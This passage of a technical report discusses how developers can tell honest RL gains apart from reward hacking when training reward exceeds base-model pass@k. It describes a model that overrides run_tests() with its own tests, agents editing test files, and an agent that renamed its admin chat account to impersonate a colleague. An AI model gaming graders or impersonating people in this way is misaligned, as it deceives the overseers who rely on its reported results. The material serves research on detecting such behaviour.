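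When Sun, Cao and colleagues rewarded a model only for programs that passed every test, it made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed let the model learn, but this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then continued training from a checkpoint of that second run, again rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did so, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

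A model can succeed many times while its average reward stays near zero. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 rollouts. If one in 10,000 succeeded, there would be about 35 successes. Most of the 742 training puzzles would then have none, and the model could only master the whole family by applying what it learned on a few puzzles to the rest. It also solved the 100 test puzzles, which were not in the training set.

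A newly discovered exploit could produce the same curve, so a sudden jump alone does not distinguish the two explanations. The warm-up reward is partial credit, so it is not comparable with pass@k.

The recipe does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Practice on other families also helped only in some cases. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the model first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model nearly mastered HAS after practice on matching colour patterns, but its success stayed low after practice on reading the colours as binary numbers. HAS also depends on finding patterns, so the kind of practice mattered more than its difficulty.

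### Curricula with outside help

Some curricula from 2026 give the model a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues' method uses teacher solutions to only 20 problems per round. The current model solves ten of these only after dozens of attempts, and the other ten are slightly too hard for it to solve in 256 attempts. Over three rounds, the teacher solves at most 60 training problems, but pass@256 rises on separate benchmarks. The model must therefore be applying something it learned from the training problems to the benchmark problems, although part of what it learned came from the teacher.

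In other cases, the supervised examples account for most of the improvement. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports tests on problems that apply four string operations in a row, such as rotating the letters or changing their case. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. After a supervised warm-up on combined operations, accuracy was about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% and 61%, with half the token budget of the runs without a warm-up.

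The base model for a ceiling check here is the checkpoint after the warm-up, because reinforcement learning starts from it. Measuring pass@k before the warm-up would set the ceiling too low and credit reinforcement learning with what the model learned from the warm-up examples.

### Combining known skills in one answer

A model can also solve a new prompt by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function by having it solve problems with the definitions visible, then fine-tuning it on its correct answers with the definitions removed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), with the definitions still hidden. The test problems combined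 functions that the model had not practised during reinforcement learning.

Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but left accuracy on problems with three or more functions near zero. Practice on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to about 15% on four-function problems. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%, so the training method mattered as well as the data.

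The model's errors also changed in kind. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the nesting and treated the problem as a single function in more than half of its responses, and it misread the structure in most of the rest. After training on pairs of functions, it no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common error was a mistake inside one of the functions.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, adapted this task and fine-tuned a model on solutions to three-step problems. They then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single steps or three-step problems, and tested it on four-step combinations it had not seen. The starting accuracies give upper bounds on average base pass@8, as in the earlier GSM8K calculation:

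| Test problems | Before RL | After RL on single skills | After RL on combinations | Upper bound on base pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, three functions | 5% | near 0% | about 30% | 34% |
| Yuan and colleagues, four functions | 1% | near 0% | about 15% | 8% |
| Kong and colleagues, four steps | 4.8% | 14.8% | 42.6% | 33% |

In the last two rows, one attempt by the model trained on combinations succeeds more often than eight attempts by the base model. A ceiling check at k = 8 would flag both results, even though the model never trained on problems of that depth.

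*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics by joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on joined pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80.4% and 70.1%. Both models in each comparison had undergone reinforcement learning, so these results show the value of practising combinations but don't measure base pass@k.

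### Why isolated skills often fail to combine

The strongest evidence that models don't easily combine separately learned skills comes from OMEGA, the collection of generated math problems that Dragoi and colleagues used. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, always in separate problems, and tested it on problems that require both. The separate skills improved, in one case by nearly 70 points, but most combined problems improved by about six points or less. A model that practised finding greatest common divisors and polynomial roots made no progress on problems that needed both.

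Two pairs of closely related skills did better, with gains of 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. Replacing one skill in the pair with a similar one greatly reduced the gain, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

Yuan and colleagues argue that OMEGA's training problems gave the model no reason to learn how to combine skills. Their own runs on single functions failed in the same way. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three model families. They trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees, with either a single operation or a sequence of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of problem, but training on single operations helped little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions.

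In another experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues found that a model doesn't always need to practice skills together to combine them. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and a moving container. Its score on problems that combined two features rose from near zero to 60–70%. They suggest that merging parts of a program is easier than merging two lines of mathematical reasoning.

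Researchers also disagree about what the starting model needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned two kinds of arithmetic problem separately. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems then helped only if the earlier supervised data had included some chains of two. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, because their supervised stage covered only single functions. One possible explanation, from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), is that Yuan and colleagues' Llama model may already have learned from its pretraining text how to combine steps, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that ability. The gain is legitimate either way, but it may owe less to new learning than the string experiments suggest.

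In the successful cases, the starting model could already carry out the individual steps, at least occasionally, and the training set included problems within its reach that required much the same procedure as the harder ones. In most of the experiments on combining skills, the model practised some combinations during training. Developers can check for both conditions before attributing an exceedance to transfer. Transfer is a much weaker explanation if the training set has no solvable problems related to the flagged prompt.

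Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Their model usually learned to use a pattern in three-number puzzles before it used the pattern's extensions in four-number ones. If training logs show reward rising on related easy prompts well before it rises on the flagged prompts, that is weak evidence of transfer, because an exploit can also start on easy prompts and spread.

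### Leaving the flagged prompts out

A more direct test is to remove the flagged prompts and any near-duplicates from the training set and repeat the run from the same base model. The developer then samples the new model on the removed prompts and compares its success rate with base pass@k. If the rate still exceeds the limit, the model did not need reward on those prompts to solve them. That rules out exploits it could only have learned there, such as memorising a wrong stored answer or taking advantage of one task's faulty tests.

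The star-graph experiment is in effect such a test. Training on the smaller graphs alone gave the model about three-quarters of the success rate it reached when the training set included hard graphs.

Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the three-number training set, and every puzzle built on an extension of it, such as A/B + C + D, from the four-number set. The base model could write expressions of these forms, but very rarely wrote one that solved the given puzzle. After training on the remaining puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the removed patterns correctly. Models trained on the full set of three- and four-number puzzles also solved about 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

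Failure on the removed prompts is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed some practice on them to finish learning an honest skill, as the gap between 65% and 85% suggests. Kong and colleagues removed eight of 24 string functions from reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell on combinations that used those functions. Adding the functions back as single-step problems did little for deeper combinations, but adding combinations that used them largely restored performance. A developer who removes every example of a necessary skill should expect failure even if the original reward was honest.

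A developer can avoid the expense of repeating a run by setting aside a random tenth of the prompts before training. With 2,000 prompts, this leaves 200 on which the model never receives reward. If the model's success rate exceeds base pass@k about as often on these as on the training prompts, exploits specific to single prompts explain little of the excess. The comparison is imprecise when this happens on few prompts. If the success rate exceeds base pass@k on 10 of the 200, the 95% interval for the true share is about 3% to 9%.

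Neither version of the test can rule out an exploit that works on many prompts. Suppose a coding model learns to end the test program early in a way that the grader counts as a pass. The trick would work on every task with the same test program, including tasks the developer removed from training. The formula from Cheng, Huang and colleagues also suggests this, because it describes how any rewarded strategy spreads between similar prompts, whether or not the strategy does the intended task.

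### Testing fresh prompts from the same family

To detect a general exploit, the developer has to change the grader as well as the prompts. If a program generates the tasks, it can produce new ones of the same kind, and a trusted grader that the model never trained against can score the answers. A model that has learned to search graphs will find the paths in new graphs, but one that has learned to fool the original grader should fail unless the trusted grader has the same flaw.

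About 100 fresh prompts are enough to detect a large effect. If the trained model solves 85 of them with one attempt each, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 77% to 91%. The base model needs a new pass@k measurement on these prompts with the same grader, because they may be easier than the flagged ones.

Fresh prompts may also be harder than the flagged ones, which can make a model that didn't cheat look as if it had. In the bouncing-ball experiment, the trained model solved 70 to 85% of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on, but only 15 to 50% at medium difficulty and less than 10% at the hard level. A problem's structure matters as well as its size. In Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Park and colleagues was correct 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression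 containing the other three. Fresh prompts should therefore match the flagged ones in both size and structure.

A model that solves fresh prompts has the skill, but it may not have used it to earn its training reward. It may instead have taken a shortcut on training prompts whose answers it had memorised. The developer can check this by rescoring the saved training rollouts with the trusted grader.

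### Comparing with a recent checkpoint

Developers can also compare current training reward with the pass@k of a more recent checkpoint than the base model, such as one from 100 steps earlier. That checkpoint's pass@k reflects whatever the model had learned from other prompts by then. If a prompt's success rate has risen from zero to 2% by that checkpoint, its pass@64 is about 73%, so a current success rate of 60% would not be flagged.

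In each round of their curriculum, Cai and colleagues sample the updated model up to 256 times on every problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They use the results to choose training data, but the same samples could also provide a new limit for the ceiling check.

The weakness of a moving baseline is that it can absorb a hack that the model learns gradually. Suppose the model can earn reward on a prompt only through an exploit, which it uses more and more often:

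| Training step | Success rate through the exploit | pass@64 of the starting model | pass@64 of the checkpoint 100 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% | – |
| 100 | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 200 | 30% | 6% | 73% |
| 300 | 90% | 6% | over 99.9% |

The fixed baseline triggers an alarm from step 200 onwards, but the moving baseline never does. A legitimate skill could produce the same figures, so the lack of an alarm from the moving baseline shows only that the change was gradual.

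Conversely, legitimate learning can be sudden enough to trigger a false alarm even with a moving baseline. In the Manufactoria run, success rose from below 1% to nearly 100%. A prompt with a 0.1% success rate at the earlier checkpoint has a pass@64 of only 6%, so a jump like this would trigger one. Comparing checkpoints that are closer together may avoid this, but it also makes a gradually growing hack easier to miss.

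Developers should therefore keep the original baseline and use the moving one to find when the excess appeared. If reward exceeds the original baseline but not the moving one, they can go back through the checkpoints and read the first successful rollouts on the flagged prompts. A slowly learned exploit should already be visible in those rollouts.

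## Gains that accumulate over many tool-use turns

Training reward can also legitimately exceed base pass@k on long tasks, because a small improvement at each step can compound into a large one over the whole rollout. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The success rate is then p^20. A base model that gets 80% of steps right solves the task 1.2% of the time, and its pass@64 is about 52%. If training raises the rate per step to 98%, the model succeeds in 67% of single attempts, which is higher than the base model's pass@64.

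The effect grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps needed | Base success (80% per step) | Base pass@64 | Trained success (98% per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 99.9% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 7.6% | 54.5% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.8% | 44.6% |

On ten-step tasks, 64 attempts by the base model almost always include a success, so the trained model's success rate stays below the base model's pass@64. On 40-step tasks, the trained model's success rate is more than 50 times the base model's pass@64. Raising k to 256 increases the base model's pass@k to 95% on 20-step tasks, but only to about 3% on 40-step tasks.

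Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use a model's per-step accuracy, p, to estimate the longest task it can complete. The model has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives about three steps at 80% accuracy and 34 steps at 98%.

### Malformed tool calls

Errors in how a tool call is written multiply in the same way. A call usually has to name an existing tool and give its arguments in a fixed format. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a program checks every call against rules like these during training, and the first violation ends the rollout with a reward of −1. A model that writes each call correctly with probability v gets through N calls with probability v^N, so at v = 0.9 it completes only 12% of 20-call rollouts.

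In a task with many tool calls, a format error can cause a failure at any call, whereas a single-answer task has only one chance for such a failure per attempt. Learning the call syntax can therefore be enough to raise training reward above the base model's pass@k. Suppose a base model chooses the right action 98% of the time but writes only 80% of its calls correctly. It then solves a task that needs 20 correct calls 0.8% of the time, and its pass@64 is 39%. If training teaches it to write every call correctly, its success rate rises to 67%, even though its choice of actions is no better.

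Other environments let the model try again after a malformed call. In the experiments in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model received an error message and could retry, so a mistake wasted a turn instead of the whole rollout. Call errors may still matter in such environments. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. This is only a correlation, and harder tasks may cause both.

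### What the formula leaves out

The formula p^N assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and show that real models violate them. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its totals right.

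Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. For the others, one mistake makes the next more likely, so the steps are not independent.

Evidence from whole tasks is harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models over 23,392 attempts. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than it would be if each step succeeded or failed independently. The study suggests that models tend to persist in an error once they have made one. But success was about the same on long and very long tasks, at 50.5% and 52.1%, so the decline did not keep accelerating.

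Long tasks also differ from short ones in ways other than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, for the usual kinds of curve, a plot of success against task length cannot rule out that the risk of failure rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

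Such agreement suggests that a model solves some tasks almost always and others almost never. Extra attempts add little in either case, so the base model's average pass@64 stays low and is easier for training reward to exceed.

### A pass@k with a turn limit

On tasks with tools, the base model is limited by the number of turns in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds when each may use the environment at most T times. The estimator is the earlier pass@k formula, where c is now the number of successes among n rollouts with turn limit T. When T = 0, the model must answer without tools, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

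Extra rollouts cannot always replace extra turns, so both numbers are necessary. Consider the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The model must search for the director's name before it can search for that person's nationality. If each rollout allows only one search, it ends before the model can use the name, and the next rollout starts without it. Even 64 such rollouts would never reach the second search.

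In practice, a model can sometimes avoid the second search. On questions of this kind, the base model in the study by Zhai and colleagues had a pass@64 of 3% without searches, 67% with one search and 77% with up to five, so most of the questions did not require two searches. The tool searched only ten paragraphs per question, so a lucky query could find the second fact directly, and the model may have known or guessed some of the answers.

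### Searches that depend on each other

Zhai and colleagues used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve problems that its base model cannot. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which draws on two paragraphs of text. Half of the 200 questions compare two things, so the model can plan both searches from the start. In the other half, the second search depends on the result of the first. The model earned a reward only if its final answer matched the reference answer.

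They then tested 100 new questions of each kind and 100 mathematics problems, which had no search tool and did not appear in training. Each model made 64 attempts per problem, with up to five searches on the search questions. A problem counts as solved here if at least one attempt succeeded:

| Test problems | Solved by base model | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
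| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 43.3% |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 27.8% |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 33.5% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expands what the agent can do, mainly on dependent searches, but the gain over the base model is small and uncertain. The trained model gained three mathematics problems and lost three without any practice in mathematics, so a few problems can be gained or lost by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. Their 95% intervals for dependent searches overlap, at 2 to 8 problems gained and 1 to 5 lost.

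The result also gives little reason to single out dependent searches, because independent ones had the same 5 to 1 split. Together, the two kinds split 10 to 2, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that training on searches helped, but it comes from a single training run.

A comparison with supervised training gives a firmer result. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the base model on written solutions to the same 200 training questions. This copy and the model trained with reinforcement learning differed on ten dependent-search problems, and the reinforcement learning model solved nine of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Part of the difference arose because fine-tuning made the copy worse than the base model, which solved 77 dependent-search problems to the copy's 73.

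An averaged ceiling check at k = 64 would not have flagged a problem. On dependent searches, the trained model succeeded in 33.5% of single attempts, slightly below the base model's pass@1 of 36.3% and far below its pass@64 of 77%. Average reward during training settled at roughly 33% to 50%, well below the ceiling measured on the test questions.

If the five dependent-search problems that only the trained model solved had been training prompts, a per-prompt check would have flagged them. Zhai and colleagues read the rollouts on these problems. The base model always began with a sensible search, but then repeated the question in other words, searched too narrowly or took the wrong name from the result. The trained model began with nearly the same search and copied the right name into the next one. This looks like a legitimate improvement at a single step, although 64 failures do not prove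 that the base model could never do the same.

### Recovering from mistakes

A later study found larger gains over a wider range of tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with their base models on four interactive benchmarks:

- **FrozenLake** is a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole.
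- **DeepCoder-MT** lets the model submit a program, see which tests fail and revise it.
- **BFCL** tests whether the model can use software tools through function calls.
- **InterCode-SQL** asks it to answer questions by querying a database.

The trained models' pass@k stayed above the base models' as k rose to 128, including on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Other training algorithms and two models from other families gave similar results. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up on single answers. But these comparisons of trained and base models use the same k for both, so they are not ceiling checks.

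According to the simple formula, the trained models should have been better at individual steps. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the two benchmarks where they could grade one action at a time. They placed the 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and compared the actions' average quality. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they ran the submitted program and counted the tests it passed.

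| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, directly after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's final success when continuing after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's final success when continuing after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were no better than the base model's and may have been slightly worse. It did better after an error. Zhu and colleagues introduced these errors artificially, by making a bad move in the game or having a smaller model damage the program. A test with real errors had a similar result. After 191 failed tool calls on BFCL, the trained model corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

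There seems to be plenty of room for this kind of improvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

### A better formula for long rollouts

The example at the start of this section is therefore misleading about how the gain arises. If the model corrects more of its mistakes, whole-task success can rise sharply even if it makes its first mistake just as often as before.

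Wang, Wen and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which a rollout is on track, off track or beyond repair. At each step, a rollout that is on track goes off track with probability q. One that is off track gets back on track with probability r or becomes beyond repair with probability b. With their illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of being on track after 100 steps from about 5% to about 60%.

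Over 200 steps, the same model gives success rates of 0.2% without recovery and 37% with it. The base model's pass@64 would be about 13%, well below the trained model's 37% success rate, even though q is the same for both.

Recovery takes extra turns, and the gains that Zhu and colleagues measured largely depended on having them. The next table shows how many percentage points the trained 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 was above or below the base model's when both had only part of the usual turn limit:

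| Share of full turn limit | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT | BFCL | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.6 | −4.8 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +6.0 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| 75% | +9.4 | +8.7 | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| 100% | +10.8 | +10.7 | +3.8 | +12.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, the advantage disappeared on all four benchmarks. Some tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but both models still scored well below the maximum possible under that limit.

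The pattern depends on the training method. On FrozenLake, two algorithms that give the model more detailed feedback on each step kept an advantage of about eight points even with only a quarter of the turns. Zhu and colleagues also trained models with a turn limit that varied randomly between tasks. This improved single actions as well as whole rollouts, probably because the model could no longer rely on having turns left to retry.

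Developers can lower the turn limit as a rough test of why training reward exceeds base-model pass@k. If the excess shrinks as the limit falls, the model may have become better at recovering from mistakes, since an exploit that takes only one or two turns would usually still work under a tight limit. The test cannot rule out an exploit, because a longer one would also fail when the model runs out of turns.

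### Equal limits for both models

For a task with tools, the baseline has to match the training run's turn limit as well as its token limit. The token limit has to cover the whole rollout, including the text that the tools return, because long tool outputs can use up the tokens before the model finishes. If the training prompt states how many turns remain, as it did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the baseline prompt should too.

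Allowing the base model more turns can lower its score, even though in principle it could leave the extra turns unused. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the base model's pass@1 on independent searches fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five, while the trained model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The base model therefore went from slightly ahead to clearly behind. Measuring the base model at a few limits, including the one used in training, would reveal such a reversal.

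The same turn limit can also restrict one tool-call format far more than another. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) compares agents that write Python programs with agents that make one call at a time in JSON. A Python program can loop over many calls in one turn, while the JSON agent needs a separate turn for each. Among discarded rollouts, 25.76% of the JSON ones had run out of turns, compared with 0.02% of the Python ones. A baseline should therefore use the same call format as the training run, and developers should report how often each model reaches the limit.

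### Correct tool instructions

The base model also needs an accurate description of the tools in its prompt. Liu, Tan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions for 2,748 tasks in up to 32 ways, for example by merging several tools into one or renaming them. The available actions and the correct solutions stayed the same. Across eleven models, success ranged from 0% to 97%, depending only on the description. Merging all the tools in a subject area into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. When the arguments were also nested inside one another, every model's success fell by between 19 and 73 points.

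Training improved performance with a tool description only if that description appeared in the training data. A trained model therefore has an advantage with the tools it was trained on, and part of its gain may come from learning an awkward interface. To measure that part of the gain, developers can test the base model with several equivalent descriptions of each tool, as they would try several prompts for a single-answer task.

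The developer has to generate new rollouts to test whether malformed tool calls explain the excess. Rescoring saved responses works for single answers, but when the environment rejects a call, the model never receives the result, and the rest of the rollout might have gone differently if it had. In the new rollouts, the developer can let the environment repair harmless syntax errors for both models, or use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make a call malformed. If the trained model no longer exceeds the base model's pass@k with either change, malformed calls explain the excess.

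Measuring pass@64 with these new rollouts takes about 2.6 million model calls for 2,000 tasks of 20 turns each, so it makes sense to start with the flagged tasks.

### Starting the base model partway through

A more precise control starts the base model from intermediate points of the trained model's successful rollouts. The developer saves the environment's state every few steps, restores one of these snapshots and lets the base model continue. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a robot simulator that can save and restore states this way, and they use the snapshots to start both training and test rollouts from normal, partly finished and faulty states.

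If small errors at many steps explain why training reward exceeds the base model's pass@k, the base model's success rate should rise steadily as it starts closer to the end of the task. For a 20-step task with an 80% chance of success at each step, the base model succeeds 1.2% of the time from the beginning, 3.5% with 15 steps left, 11% with ten left and 33% with five left. Even 64 rollouts from each point would show the trend, although the estimate from the beginning would be rough.

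A sudden jump instead means that most of the difficulty lies in one step. For example, if the base model always fails from the snapshot after step 11 but succeeds 40% of the time from the one after step 12, a developer should read what the trained model did in step 12. It may have found the right file or made a good decision, but it may also have disabled a test. If an exploit happened before the snapshot, the base model only has to finish an already compromised task, so a high success rate from there does not show that the rollout was legitimate.

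The rollout's history can also help the base model. Sinha and colleagues found that models do better when earlier turns contain fewer mistakes, and a successful rollout may contain few. The trained model's written reasoning may even include the rest of the plan. Developers can reduce this advantage by keeping only the actions and tool outputs in the history.

Developers can also use snapshots to study recovery by starting both models from states that follow a mistake, as Zhu and colleagues did. If the trained model succeeds more often by fixing the mistake, better recovery is a plausible reason that training reward exceeds base-model pass@k. Developers still have to read the continuations, because a model could also get past a failed test by editing the test.

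This method needs an environment that developers can fully restore, such as a test database. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent can also change things outside its own system. For example, a developer cannot take back a message that the agent has sent.

### Measuring how likely each action was

Another control requires no new rollouts. For each turn of a successful rollout, the developer calculates the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's action, given the history up to that point. This shows whether the trained model did anything that would be very unusual for the base model.

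Zhai and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on 200 of the trained model's successful rollouts on dependent searches. Perplexity was 2.07 on the text of the searches (a typical probability of about 48% per token) and 3.08 on the reasoning and answers (about 32%). The searches were therefore close to what the base model would have written, and training changed how the model used the results more than it changed the searches.

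On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues calculated the negative log-likelihood of each action under the base model (lower means more probable). The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped considerably.

The two models differed much more when Zhu and colleagues compared the probability each gave to complete rollouts, including the reasoning. For the trained model's successful rollouts, the logarithm of the probability ratio reached about 228 in favour of the trained model, compared with 26 for the base model's successful rollouts. Small differences at each turn had added up, which is why a base model may rarely complete a sequence even if every action in it is plausible. The gap remained large, at about 186, when they compared rollouts of similar length.

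This ratio covers only one exact wording, so it does not measure how often the base model would solve the task. A model can usually express the same action in many ways and may have other routes to the solution. A model also tends to assign its own rollouts a higher probability than another model does, so some difference is almost inevitable. The scores for separate actions are more useful because they show which turns are most unusual. The developer can then start the base model from snapshots to see whether those turns mattered.

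### Exploits made of ordinary actions

A rollout may be an exploit even if every action in it is plausible under the base model. For example, a coding agent might get a faulty program to pass by opening a test file, changing an expected value, running the tests again and submitting its work. Programmers do all of these things for good reasons, so a base model trained on their work may assign each one a high probability.

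Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a real rollout in which the individual actions looked normal but the combination was wrong. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It was logged in to the company's chat system as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply until the run ended. Renaming the account was outside the task and earned no reward, but a careless grader that checked only whether a message had been sent under the right name could have rewarded it.

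Compounding also increases the success rate of exploits with several steps. If an exploit takes four actions and the base model chooses each of them 10% of the time, it completes the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, which gives a pass@64 of 0.6%. If training raises each probability to 97%, the exploit succeeds 89% of the time. A legitimate skill could produce the same figures, and checking for individual actions that the base model rarely takes would find none.

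Developers therefore have to look at the combined effect of a rollout's actions. They can list every file, record and account that the rollout changed and compare the list with what the task required. This comparison will distinguish a rollout that repaired the program and left the tests alone from one that rewrote the tests, even if the actions in both are equally likely under the base model.

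## Judging the exceedance that remains

The controls for the benign causes require very different amounts of compute. Rescoring saved text takes almost none, while repeating a training run without certain prompts can take as much as the original run. Developers can start with the controls that need little compute and save the others for prompts that are still flagged.

### The order of the controls

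| Control | Cost | Result that clears a prompt | Result that keeps it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise the settings | At most one new set of base-model samples | With equal settings and plain 0/1 scores, base pass@k reaches the trained model's success rate | The success rate is still higher |
| Rescore stored outputs | Almost none | Base pass@k reaches the success rate under a tolerant grader | The gap remains under the tolerant grader |
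| Remeasure the base model with better prompts | One set of samples per prompt format | Base pass@k reaches the success rate with the best format | No format closes the gap |
| Raise k on flagged prompts | Hundreds of samples per flagged prompt | New samples put pass@k above the success rate | The limit stays lower, and the two intervals do not overlap |
| Run transfer and multi-turn tests | A new training run or many long rollouts | The honest explanation holds up, and a trusted grader accepts the rewarded outputs | The success disappears, or depends on one unexplained step |

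Although rescoring takes less compute, equalising the settings comes first because a response that ran out of tokens may contain no answer to rescore. If the intervals in the fourth row overlap, the prompt needs more samples.

The first four controls correct or raise the limit. Transfer and multi-turn tests leave it unchanged and check whether the model could have exceeded it honestly. Even if it could, the model may have earned its reward another way, so these tests need supporting evidence from the outputs.

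### Honest gains and hacks in the same run

Finding a benign cause does not rule out cheating in the same run. For example, a strict grader may have rejected most of the base model's correct answers, which explains a high average, while the trained model also learned to cheat on some tasks.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a setting where both things happen. They trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5.

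In an earlier version of the experiment, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to test problems were hacks, meaning the program passed only the tests the model had written itself. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time.

The model also got better at solving problems without hacking. In the 2026 runs, the base model solved about 20% of the training problems per attempt, and this rate had risen to about 35% by the time hacking took over. Models trained without the flaw also ended well above the base model's rate of roughly 12% on the test problems. A developer who stopped investigating after finding the legitimate 15-point gain on the training problems would have missed the hacking.

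An averaged ceiling check at k = 16 would have flagged the hacking model on the test problems. An average success rate of 12% allows an average pass@16 of at most 87%, but about 93% of the hacking model's answers would have passed its grader.

Difficulty also affects whether a model hacks. All ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set, where the base model started at 49%. Hard prompts also have a low base pass@k, so benign exceedances and those caused by hacking are likely to occur in the same part of the training set.

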